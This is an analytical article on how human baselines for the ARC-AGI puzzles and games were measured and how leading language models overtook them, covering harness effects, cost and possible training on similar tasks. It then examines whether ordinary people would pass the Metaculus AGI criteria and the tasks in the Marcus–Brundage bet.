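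ARC Prize has often cited a much higher human score. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and together solved every one. The gap of more than 30 points probably arose because these two testers were unusually good. The private set seems to be somewhat harder than the public one, so easier puzzles can't explain it. In *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), Chollet, Knoop and colleagues associate scores above 97% with people at the higher end of the intelligence distribution.

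### ARC-AGI-2: five averages for one test

The foundation ran its own study for the second series. Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 people came to 90-minute sessions, mostly at a venue in San Diego. They worked alone at computers and received $115 to $150, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. Each puzzle in the final test was given to between two and ten of them.

A candidate puzzle advanced if at least two people solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts. A partial solution was therefore enough for puzzles with several test grids, although two more testers later completed every puzzle in the evaluation sets.

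At least five different averages for ARC-AGI-2 are in circulation:

- **62%** is the share of all attempts at a test grid that succeeded (8,277 of 13,405). It includes many puzzles that the foundation later threw out.
- **66%** also appears in Chollet and colleagues' paper as a share of attempted test grids, and the paper doesn't explain how it differs from the 62%. It is the figure that Scientific American printed for the average person.
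- **75%** is an average over puzzles after selection. It appears to include the large public training set, where the foundation put the puzzles that most people found easy.
- **60%** has appeared on ARC Prize's website as the human average, but it isn't clear which puzzles it covers.
- **53%** is an estimate for the 120 semi-private puzzles, which are the ones the foundation uses to score commercial models.

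The last figure comes from a chart in the paper showing how many people solved each puzzle. On the semi-private set, an average of about 4.8 people solved each one. The average person therefore solved 53% of the puzzles if nine people tried each one, or 48% if ten did. This is the best figure to compare with a model's official score. A model that scores 60% on this set is 40 points below the human panel and probably a little better than the average tester.

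The average may understate what people can do, because the testers had a financial incentive to skip hard puzzles. Successful solutions took a median of 2.2 minutes, which works out at more than $2 a minute in bonuses. A ten-minute puzzle with an even chance of success would have earned 25 cents a minute on average. Chollet and colleagues counted any puzzle that a person looked at for more than five seconds as an attempt, so skipping it after that counted as a failure.

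On the other hand, the participants' professional skills don't seem to explain why they did well. Occupation, programming ability, mathematical background and self-rated skill at puzzles had no clear relationship with the results, though these are crude measures.

### Why a two-person rule lets hard tasks through

A rule that two people must solve a task doesn't guarantee that the task is easy, because in a group of ten, two may solve it while the other eight fail.

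If only 20% of people can solve a puzzle and ten people chosen at random try it, the chance that nobody solves it is 0.8^10, or about 10.7%. The chance that exactly one person does is 10 × 0.2 × 0.8^9, or about 26.8%. The puzzle passes if at least two people solve it, which happens about 62% of the time.

| Share of people who can solve the task | Chance that at least two of ten solve it |
|---|---|
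| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 99% |

If a designer wrote 100 puzzles that a typical person has a 20% chance of solving, about 62 would make it into the test. The human panel would score 100% on that test, while a typical person would fail four out of five puzzles.

Selection also raises the measured solving rate. Testers would have solved the 62 kept puzzles about 28% of the time, even though only 20% of people can solve them, because a puzzle is more likely to be kept if its group happened to include some good solvers. To get an unbiased rate, the designer would have to give the kept puzzles to new people. The 53% for ARC-AGI-2 may be slightly too high because of this selection.

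The rule is even weaker with more testers. With 14 instead of ten, a puzzle that 20% of people can solve would pass 80% of the time.

*ARCANA* (2026), which introduces another set of reasoning puzzles, reports both kinds of score for the same participants. Individuals solved 69% of the 200 tasks on average, while 96% of the tasks were solved by at least two people. One of the other eight tasks depends on Kepler's second law of planetary motion, which only one of six participants knew, and it would have passed if a second person in the group had known it.

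### ARC-AGI-3: what happened in San Francisco

For the games, the foundation tested people several times a week at a centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize reports 458 participants, while the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The final test includes 135 of those games. The participants were members of the public with varied jobs, incomes and education, and the organizers didn't tell them the session was related to AI. The foundation paid them roughly $130 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each game they completed.

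Each person could try a game only once, though they could restart a level. After 20 minutes the staff asked them to finish, and after 30 they had to stop. People got through about nine games per session. If fewer than two people completed a game, the foundation sent it back to its developer for changes or dropped it.

The foundation has published the results for the 25 public games. Players completed every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, but the games differ enormously:

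| Game | Attempts | Completed every level |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 (100%) |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 (69%) |
| ls20 | 13 | 6 (46%) |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 (28%) |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 (17%) |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 (14%) |
| **All 25 games** | **342** | **145 (42%)** |

The game lp85 had far more players than any other and pulls the total down a little. Without it, the completion rate is 45%.

In ten of the 25 games, at least half of the players finished. In the other 15, a model that fails to finish has done no worse than most people who tried. However, so few people played each game that only four games have clear evidence on whether most people could finish. The 95% confidence interval for the completion rate is entirely above 50% for r11l and entirely below it for lp85, sp80 and bp35.

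Many of the people who didn't finish still got a long way. In bp35, only two of the 14 players finished, but ten completed at least six of the nine levels. In ka59, however, half of the ten players completed one level or none. Completion rates alone would understate how well people do, so a comparison with models needs to count partial progress, as the official score does.

### What would an average person score?

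A typical person's score under the official rules is hard to determine. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) note in *Tycho* that the public replays don't identify players across games, so nobody can add up one person's results over all 25.

The public table gives a rough upper limit on human scores, because it shows how many levels the ten best players of each game completed, and the official rules cap a player's score for a game at the weighted share of levels completed. In ka59, which has seven levels, three of the ten completed every level and could have scored up to 100%. One completed six levels, for at most 75%, and another completed five, for at most 54%. Two completed only the first level (4%), and three completed none. Even if all ten had played efficiently enough to reach these limits, their average would have been 44%.

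The same calculation for all 25 games gives an average ceiling of 59% to 64%, depending on how far the players outside the top ten got. The true average score must be lower, because people lose marks for extra moves. If they earned 75% of the available marks on the levels they completed, which is only a guess, the average would be about 44% to 48%.

Some independent evidence suggests that people who finish the games still lose marks for taking extra moves. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), Liu, Warrier and colleagues recruited people online and asked them to think aloud while playing the public games. The 144 complete playthroughs, from 64 people, averaged about 950 moves. That is about 40% more than the official baselines, which average about 680 moves per game, judging by figures in Lehmann and colleagues' paper. A player who took 40% more moves than the baseline on every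 level would score 51%. The comparison is loose because a few slow players can raise an average a lot, and because Liu and colleagues told participants that detailed commentary mattered more than speed.

The study kept only the successful playthroughs, so it can't improve the estimate of how many people finish. Participants also had to beat a practice game within ten minutes before starting.

### Does the scoring flatter people?

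The complaint that ARC-AGI-3's scoring guarantees humans a high score is strongest for levels that few people finished, because the baseline comes only from those who did. Only two of 14 people completed the last level of the game bp35, so the baseline is the number of moves the slower of them took. A model that finishes the level in twice as many moves scores 25% on it, while the 12 people who didn't finish would score zero.

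The rules for cleaning the data also make the human completion rate higher than it would be for everyone who sat down to play. The foundation counted a session as an attempt only if the player made more than 30 moves, which leaves out anyone who gave up almost at once. It also excluded people who raced through games with little effort, because it thought they had probably misunderstood the bonus. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of what people can do when they try.

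The original baseline, the second-best player, was even harder to match. When the foundation switched to the median in April 2026, it also released new versions of 15 public games. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) reports that the total baseline for 11 of those games rose about 20%, from 6,597 moves to 7,926. If the change of baseline caused the whole increase, a player who matched the new baseline on every level would have scored roughly 69% under the old rule.

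ARC Prize replies that its core claim is about whether people can solve the games at all. It says that each game was beaten by at least two people, and usually by five or more, from a panel of only about ten ordinary members of the public. In the public table, 16 of the 25 games were completed by five or more people. In an online discussion of *ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet added that many of the testers were unemployed or underemployed, whereas other AI tests often use people with doctorates as their human standard.

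LeGris and colleagues defend panel scores more generally. They argue that an average score measures performance under particular conditions, because it depends on the pay, the time pressure and the people who happen to sign up. Whether anyone can solve a puzzle reflects human competence and varies less from one study to the next.

Both sides have a point, because the two figures measure different things. If two people independently complete a game without instructions, the game is solvable, and a model's failure can't be put down to a flaw in its design. The panel score is good evidence that the games are solvable, but it is a poor standard for judging whether a model has reached the level of a typical person, since most of the testers would fall short of it.

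### How far do the testers represent ordinary adults?

Nearly all of the official data on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 come from people tested in two Californian cities who were willing and able to spend 90 minutes at a testing centre. Nobody has given the games to a representative national sample, so the figures for a "typical human" describe people like these.

The testers could also give up whenever they liked. Unsuccessful attempts at the games lasted a median of 5.9 minutes out of the 20 allowed, so most didn't end because time ran out. Some testers probably would never have solved the game they quit, while others may have moved on to an easier game and its $5 bonus. A larger reward for persistence might have raised the completion rate considerably, but we can't tell from the existing data by how much.

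The published human results, however, cover only the 25 public games, which are easier than the 110 private ones used for models' official scores. The average person would probably do worse on the private games than these results suggest.

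## How did language models catch up on the ARC-AGI puzzles and games?

Each version of ARC-AGI separated language models from typical people when it came out, but for less time than the version before. The separation lasted about five years for ARC-AGI-1, less than a year for ARC-AGI-2, and just over five months for ARC-AGI-3. The table compares leading scores with the average for individual testers.

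| Date | System | Score | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ARC-AGI-1: separated until December 2024** | | | **About 60%** |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | Ahead |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | Ahead |
| December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% | Behind |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 and several others | 98.5% | Behind |
| **ARC-AGI-2: separated from March 2025 to the winter of 2025–26** | | | **About 53%** |
| April 2025 | o3 | About 3% | Ahead |
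| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | Ahead |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's system, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | Level |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | Behind |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | Behind |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen's contest entry, offline | 91.25% | Behind |
| **ARC-AGI-3: separated from March to September 2026** | | | **Perhaps 44% to 48%** |
| March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.5% | Ahead |
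| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Ahead |
| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Ahead |
| July 24, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Ahead |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | Behind |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 99.9% | Behind |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard harness | 81.2% | Behind |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, standard harness | 70.3% | Behind |
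| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, provider adapter | 100% | Behind |

The ARC-AGI-1 scores up to o3 come from an announcement Chollet made before OpenAI released o3, quoted in Willison (2024). The model scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Four months later, ARC Prize found that o3 could solve hardly any of the new ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Longterm Wiki gives the scores for December 2025, and IntuitionLabs reports the jump to 84.6% two months later. Most of the later scores are in ARC Prize's *Results*.

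Chen's score of 91.25% won a contest whose entries run on limited hardware without internet access, so they can't call the large commercial models. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

The end dates are approximate, because the human averages for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3 come from public tasks and most of the models' scores come from hidden ones. This difference matters little for ARC-AGI-3, because the best score with the standard harness rose from 30% to 63% in under six weeks, and any human average in that range gives nearly the same date.

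Only the leading models have caught up on the games so far, and the games still separate many smaller or cheaper models from typical people. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%, respectively, in October. A better harness might raise these scores.

### Why models failed the games in spring 2026

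In March 2026 the best models could solve more than 80% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but made almost no progress in the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The foundation's staff wrote down a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

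Most often, a model noticed what a move did but didn't work out what the move was for. By its sixth move in the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had seen that one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. But it never worked out that it could copy the target pattern by turning the container the right way and then dipping it.

The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, the game about carrying a symbol to a matching object, as a version of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. In other runs the models played as if the game were Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and wasted moves testing rules it didn't have.

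Sometimes a model completed a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves on the false assumption that a click teleports the character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model never recovered from its mistake. Many human testers also got stuck early in this game.

Opus 4.7 tended to fail by settling on a wrong theory and acting on it confidently. GPT-5.5 came up with more theories, often including the right one, but failed because it didn't commit to any of them.

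### What changed: memory

The harness partly caused these failures, although they look like poor reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems its engineers found when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly.

First, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. This may also help explain why GPT-5.5 kept reopening questions it had nearly answered. It explains Opus 4.7's difficulties less well, because that model tended to stick with a wrong theory.

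Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history holds at most 42 screens. The human baselines average about 680 moves per game. By the later levels, the history no longer included most of the model's earlier moves.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. It still scored below the average human tester, whose score OpenAI estimated at 48%.

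### What changed: writing down the rules

Other researchers got much higher scores by having the model write the rules of each game as a program. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a harness that works roughly like this:

1. The agent writes code that reduces the screen to the few facts that matter, such as where the player is and what she is carrying.
2. It writes more code to predict how each move will change those facts.
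3. After every move, it compares the prediction with the result and corrects the program if they differ.
4. Once it trusts the predictions, it searches inside the program for a sequence of moves that wins, and then plays it.

Suppose the program has a rule that the player moves one cell to the right unless a grey wall is in the way. If the player stops at a blue cell, the program's prediction is wrong, and the agent adds blue to the list of obstacles. This check makes it harder for the agent to carry on with a false theory, as Opus 4.7 did in ka59.

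GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the 25 public games show how much a harness can add:

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| NVIDIA's, with rules written as programs | 85.1% |
| Schema, also with rules written as programs | 95.4% |

The last score is from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It is slightly inflated because they reran any game that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result.

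The choice of model also affects the score. In May, *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) reported that GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.1% with the same program-writing harness. GPT-5.5's score is above the estimated human average, so with the harness's help it had passed typical people on the public games four months before Astra did so on the hidden ones.

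Newer models may also need less help. Around the time it tested Opus 4.8, the foundation reworded its standard prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra used these notes far better than earlier models did. ARC Prize found that it invented a compact shorthand for each game. One of its notes, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn number and the player's position, load and direction. Using such notes, Astra scored 62.7% without being able to run code.

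Good harnesses also work on games that their designers haven't seen. The research group Tufa Labs won the offline ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with an open model running for nine hours on one graphics card. Its agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. According to ARC Prize (2026), Tufa Labs had found earlier in the year that handmade tools hurt its model, and that the model did better when left to improvise.

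### The harness dispute

ARC Prize now tests leading models in two ways. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter uses the developer's own memory management features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. Neither gives the model tools for running code.

In defense of the adapter, OpenAI says that it trains its models to reason privately before they act, and that this reasoning stays in the conversation when people use ChatGPT or its coding tool Codex. A harness that discards the reasoning therefore tests the model under conditions few users would encounter. OpenAI doesn't regard keeping the reasoning as special help for the games, since any customer can turn on the same settings.

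The case for a single interface is that it makes models from different companies easier to compare. If each company uses its own memory system, a higher score may reflect better memory software instead of a better model. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to win the games with only the standard harness.

Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general settings available to all customers. He acknowledged that different settings create "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

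ARC Prize tried both harnesses with Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
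| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). Much of the gain may come from a better record of the game, since the model presumably has little private reasoning to retain when effort is set to none.

Unexpectedly, the score on the standard harness falls from 35.2% to 17.5% when reasoning effort goes from none to low, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps. If so, the standard harness partly tests whether a model has learned to write good notes to itself, a useful skill that people rarely need in a 20-minute game.

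Both results are worth reporting, as long as readers don't confuse them. Constantin notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Astra had the adapter. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a large increase for two months.

The models' ranking also depends on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon drops the most without its adapter, from 97.5% to 49.8%. But the choice of harness no longer affects whether the test separates the leading models from typical people, because all three score above the estimated human average with either one. Without the adapter, Gemini 4 Argon's margin is only a couple of points, though the human estimate comes from easier games.

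### What the human players could remember and use

A fair comparison with people depends on what resources the people had. ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

| | Human tester | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Program-writing harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers earlier reasoning | Yes, imperfectly | Only through its notes | Yes, with summaries of older parts | Usually through files |
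| Can write things down | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can run code | No | No | No | Yes |

The provider adapter comes closest to the conditions people were tested under. The standard harness leaves a model much like the accountant with amnesia, who would have to write herself a note after every move, and nobody would test how well ordinary people learn that way. The program-writing harnesses give models an advantage that people didn't have, since a person who could run a search over thousands of possible moves would surely do better too.

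Even the adapter gives a model some advantages. The model's reasoning is text, so it can list coordinates and check them later, while a person has to keep them in her head. But people see the board as a picture, and the model gets a grid of symbols. It would be easy to test how much pencil and paper help human players, but no results seem to have been published. The average tester would have to gain about 50 points to match Astra with its adapter.

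### Fewer moves, more money

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and took 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. The baseline leaves out people who gave up, so Astra's lead over the typical tester is even larger. ARC Prize had instead expected that models might learn to finish the games but would need many more moves than people.

The official score understates this lead because it is capped at 115% on each level. Without the cap, a player who takes 51.7% fewer moves than the baseline on a level would score 429%. ARC Prize also found that leading models tend either to miss a game's rules or, once they have worked them out, to play about as efficiently as people.

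People are still cheaper than Astra, whose best run cost about $340 for each of the 55 hidden games ARC Prize uses to test models. ARC Prize puts the cost of its human testers at $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. If 42% of attempts succeed, as on the public games, a completed game costs about $35 including the $5 bonus, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost per game.

ARC Prize adds that the energy a tester's brain uses in a session would cost only 0.6 cents as electricity. Astra's price also has to cover chips, buildings and OpenAI's profit, so the two figures aren't comparable. A high price doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, and prices for the same performance may fall.

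### Did the developers train on similar games?

A model could also do well because its developer trained it on similar tasks, which was already a concern with the puzzles. OpenAI trained o3 on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Those puzzles are meant for practice, but training on them makes o3's score weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. In December 2025 ARC Prize found another sign of such training. A model's reasoning used the right colours for the number codes in the puzzles, although the prompt never specified which number stood for which colour.

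A model can do fairly well on these puzzles through narrow training. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 contest's public leaderboard. That is nearly as high as Opus 4.5's score a year earlier, and far above o3's 3%. Such a small model can presumably do little besides puzzles, so even a moderately good score is weak evidence of general ability.

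For the games, the suspicion is mainly about Claude Opus 5, which scored nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and could have trained it on similar games. Anthropic has not explained the gain, but there is no evidence that Anthropic used the hidden games themselves.

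Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Witness, provides a partial check on the ARC-AGI-3 results. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less there than on ARC-AGI-3, and it only tied with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. In one game with familiar mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in an unusual way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on games of the same genre.

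Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the familiar game may not have tested anything new, and that one bad result could be a fluke. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, although Opus 4.8's total score was much lower. Both explanations could be partly right, since a model can reason better in general and also have practised this kind of game.

But practice probably doesn't account for most of the progress. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 came out after the format was public, unlike earlier models. But two of those earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, together scored about 99% on the public games in Zeng and colleagues' harness, although Opus 4.8 had scored only 1.5% on the hidden games in the official test. The models seem to have already had much of the ability without being able to show it in the official test. This evidence is limited because the harness designers could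 study the public games and ARC Prize had released a few preview games in 2025.

Whether practice matters depends on the definition of intelligence. On Chollet's definition, a model that has played thousands of similar games deserves less credit for learning a new one quickly. So does a person who grew up with video games, though few people have practised as much as a model could. If the question is only whether current models can do what typical people can do, practice doesn't change the answer, as long as the games in the test are new.

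### Why ARC Prize doesn't call this AGI

ARC Prize regards Astra as a major advance, but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". This is consistent with what the foundation said when it launched the games, that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Its definition of AGI covers every skill that people can learn, and the games test only a few of them. The foundation is working on a fourth series, which it hopes to launch in early 2027.

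Many people also read too much into the low scores of spring 2026, which they took as a sign that language models couldn't learn an unfamiliar game. Some of the models that got those scores could play most of the public games well once they had a better way to remember what they had learned. A tester should at least let a model keep its own reasoning, as every human player does, before concluding that it lacks an ability.

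## Would an ordinary person pass tests based on jobs, expert exams or forecasting questions?

The leading models now beat the average human tester on the ARC-AGI puzzles and games, but they still fall short on some tests based on paid work, expert knowledge or a list of varied achievements. The tests they fall short on separate models from typical humans only if at least half of adults would pass them, and the designers have rarely checked whether they would.

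### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, and people often quote two of its questions as estimates of when AGI will arrive. The easier one is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). It requires a single system that can do four things:

1. **Conversation.** Reliably pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver award of the Loebner Prize.
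2. **Pronouns.** Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether the reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The jug would not fit under the tap because it was too tall", "it" is the jug. If "tall" becomes "low", "it" is the tap.
3. **School mathematics.** Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. In 2016 this took a score of 600 out of 800. The training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
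4. **A video game.** Learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from the 1980s, from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be able to explain what it is doing, so that a developer can't just bundle four separate programs. According to The Decoder, the tasks are supposed to be easy for a typical college graduate.

The mathematics item is clearly too hard to fit that description. By definition, about three quarters of students who take the SAT score below the 75th percentile, and only about half of American school leavers take it. About 25% of the age group would pass if the others did just as well, and about 12% if none of the others passed. The share of adults who would pass is probably lower, because many have forgotten their algebra.

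The other three items are easier. People average about 94% on WinoGrande, a large set of Winograd-style questions (Sakaguchi et al., 2019), so most would probably reach 90%. In a three-party Turing test, a person in the machine's place would win half of the games on average. Nobody seems to have measured how many adults could explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours, but many probably could if they were willing to play an old and frustrating game for that long.

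At most a quarter of people would therefore meet all four criteria. If half of people passed the Turing test, and passing it were unrelated to mathematical ability, the share would be at most about an eighth.

### Have models met the four criteria?

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, judged that models had met three of the four criteria, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronoun test and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the Atari game.

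Mollick's assessment is a little generous. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the model scored between 88% and 90% on the original Winograd questions and no more than 78% on WinoGrande. Later models have almost certainly passed 90%. GPT-4 scored 700 on SAT mathematics, well above the mark, but OpenAI hasn't shown that its training data included fewer than ten SAT exams, as the question requires. For a model trained on much of the internet, that condition is very hard to verify and quite likely unmet. The question also requires a single system, and Mollick named a different model for each item, but this matters less now that newer models can do what all three did.

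The Turing test is the most doubtful of the three. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that it was the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one in which someone is trying to make the machine fail. GPT-4.5's wins came in five-minute games, most of them small talk.

*Montezuma's Revenge* is hard for learning programs because the player has to do many things right before earning any points. In 2018 a program from OpenAI sometimes found all 24 rooms, but it needed the equivalent of more than a year of play. The leading models' results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that they could work out the keys and doors. But the ARC-AGI-3 games wait for the player to move, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* a badly timed jump is fatal. The Metaculus question was still open in the second half of 2026, so Metaculus had not accepted any system as meeting all four criteria.

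Failing this test would not distinguish a model from most people, who would fail it too, mainly because of the mathematics. That is one of the easiest items for models. Without the SAT, *Montezuma's Revenge* might separate models from ordinary people, but someone would first have to test a group of ordinary adults and a current model on the game under the same conditions.

### Metaculus's "general AI"

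The harder question drops the reference to a typical graduate. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus criteria for another forecasting site, the tasks need only be "completable by at least some humans". Again there are four:

| Item | How many people would pass? | Do current models pass? |
|---|---|---|
| A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask hard questions designed to favour the humans | About half, if a person takes the machine's place | No demonstration that Metaculus has accepted |
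| Put together a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, using suitable robot hardware | Unknown, perhaps most patient adults with steady hands | No demonstration that Metaculus has accepted |
| Average 90% on a set of multiple-choice exams, with at least 75% in every subject | Almost nobody | The average, yes. The minimum in every subject is doubtful |
| Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, on the first try | Very few, since most adults can't program | Probably, though developers rarely report this score |

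*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2020) introduced the exams, known as MMLU, which cover 57 subjects, including law, virology and abstract algebra. Online workers without special training averaged 34.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would average 89.8% if each answered only in their own field. Even a team with an expert in every subject would therefore just miss the 90% mark, and an individual has practically no chance of reaching it.

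The minimum of 75% in every subject could also fail someone who always gives the true answer. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. Not all of these were wrong answers in the key, but if more than a quarter of the key were wrong, a person who answered every virology question correctly would score below 75%.

"Completable by at least some humans" could mean that each item is possible for somebody, or that one person could do all four. The first reading is nearly true. The second would require someone who programs well, builds models and knows 57 subjects better than a team of specialists, so the criteria describe a group of people more closely than any individual.

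Metaculus does not require a full demonstration. The question can also resolve if a developer credibly states that its system meets the criteria, or if a majority of a three-person committee (the question's author and two AI experts) decides that it does. The test therefore depends partly on judgment, and forecasters have to predict what a committee might decide as well as what machines can do.

### Where the forecasts stand

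The table gives the median forecast for each question at different times:

| Time of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – |
| Mid-2025 | February 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| About November 2026 | – | April 2030 |

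The 2020 figure comes from The Decoder and the others from Metaculus. The most recent is from the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which had about 1,900 forecasters. Forecasters disagree widely. When Metaculus's median for weakly general AI was September 2027, the middle half of the forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029.

The forecast date for weakly general AI once moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. January 2026 passed without the forecast coming true, and by June the median forecast was more than two years away. Yet in the same period, most forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that AI experts had expected slower progress, and that superforecasters,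 the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most.

The two findings are compatible, because a model can improve greatly at programming and mathematics without anyone testing it on an Atari game. When the weak question resolves depends on one or two odd items, on whether anyone tests models on them, and on how strictly Metaculus interprets a rule about training data. The forecast is therefore a poor estimate of when machines will match a typical person.

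### The Marcus–Brundage bet

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* set out a bet in December 2024 between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of the bet's ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

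They describe four of the tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. They don't label the tasks individually, but the order suggests this grouping:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about the plot and characters |
| | Do the same for a new novel |
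| | Write short biographies and obituaries as good as those in the New York Times, without inventing facts |
| | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
| | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-level books, both fiction and non-fiction |
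| | Write Oscar-level screenplays |
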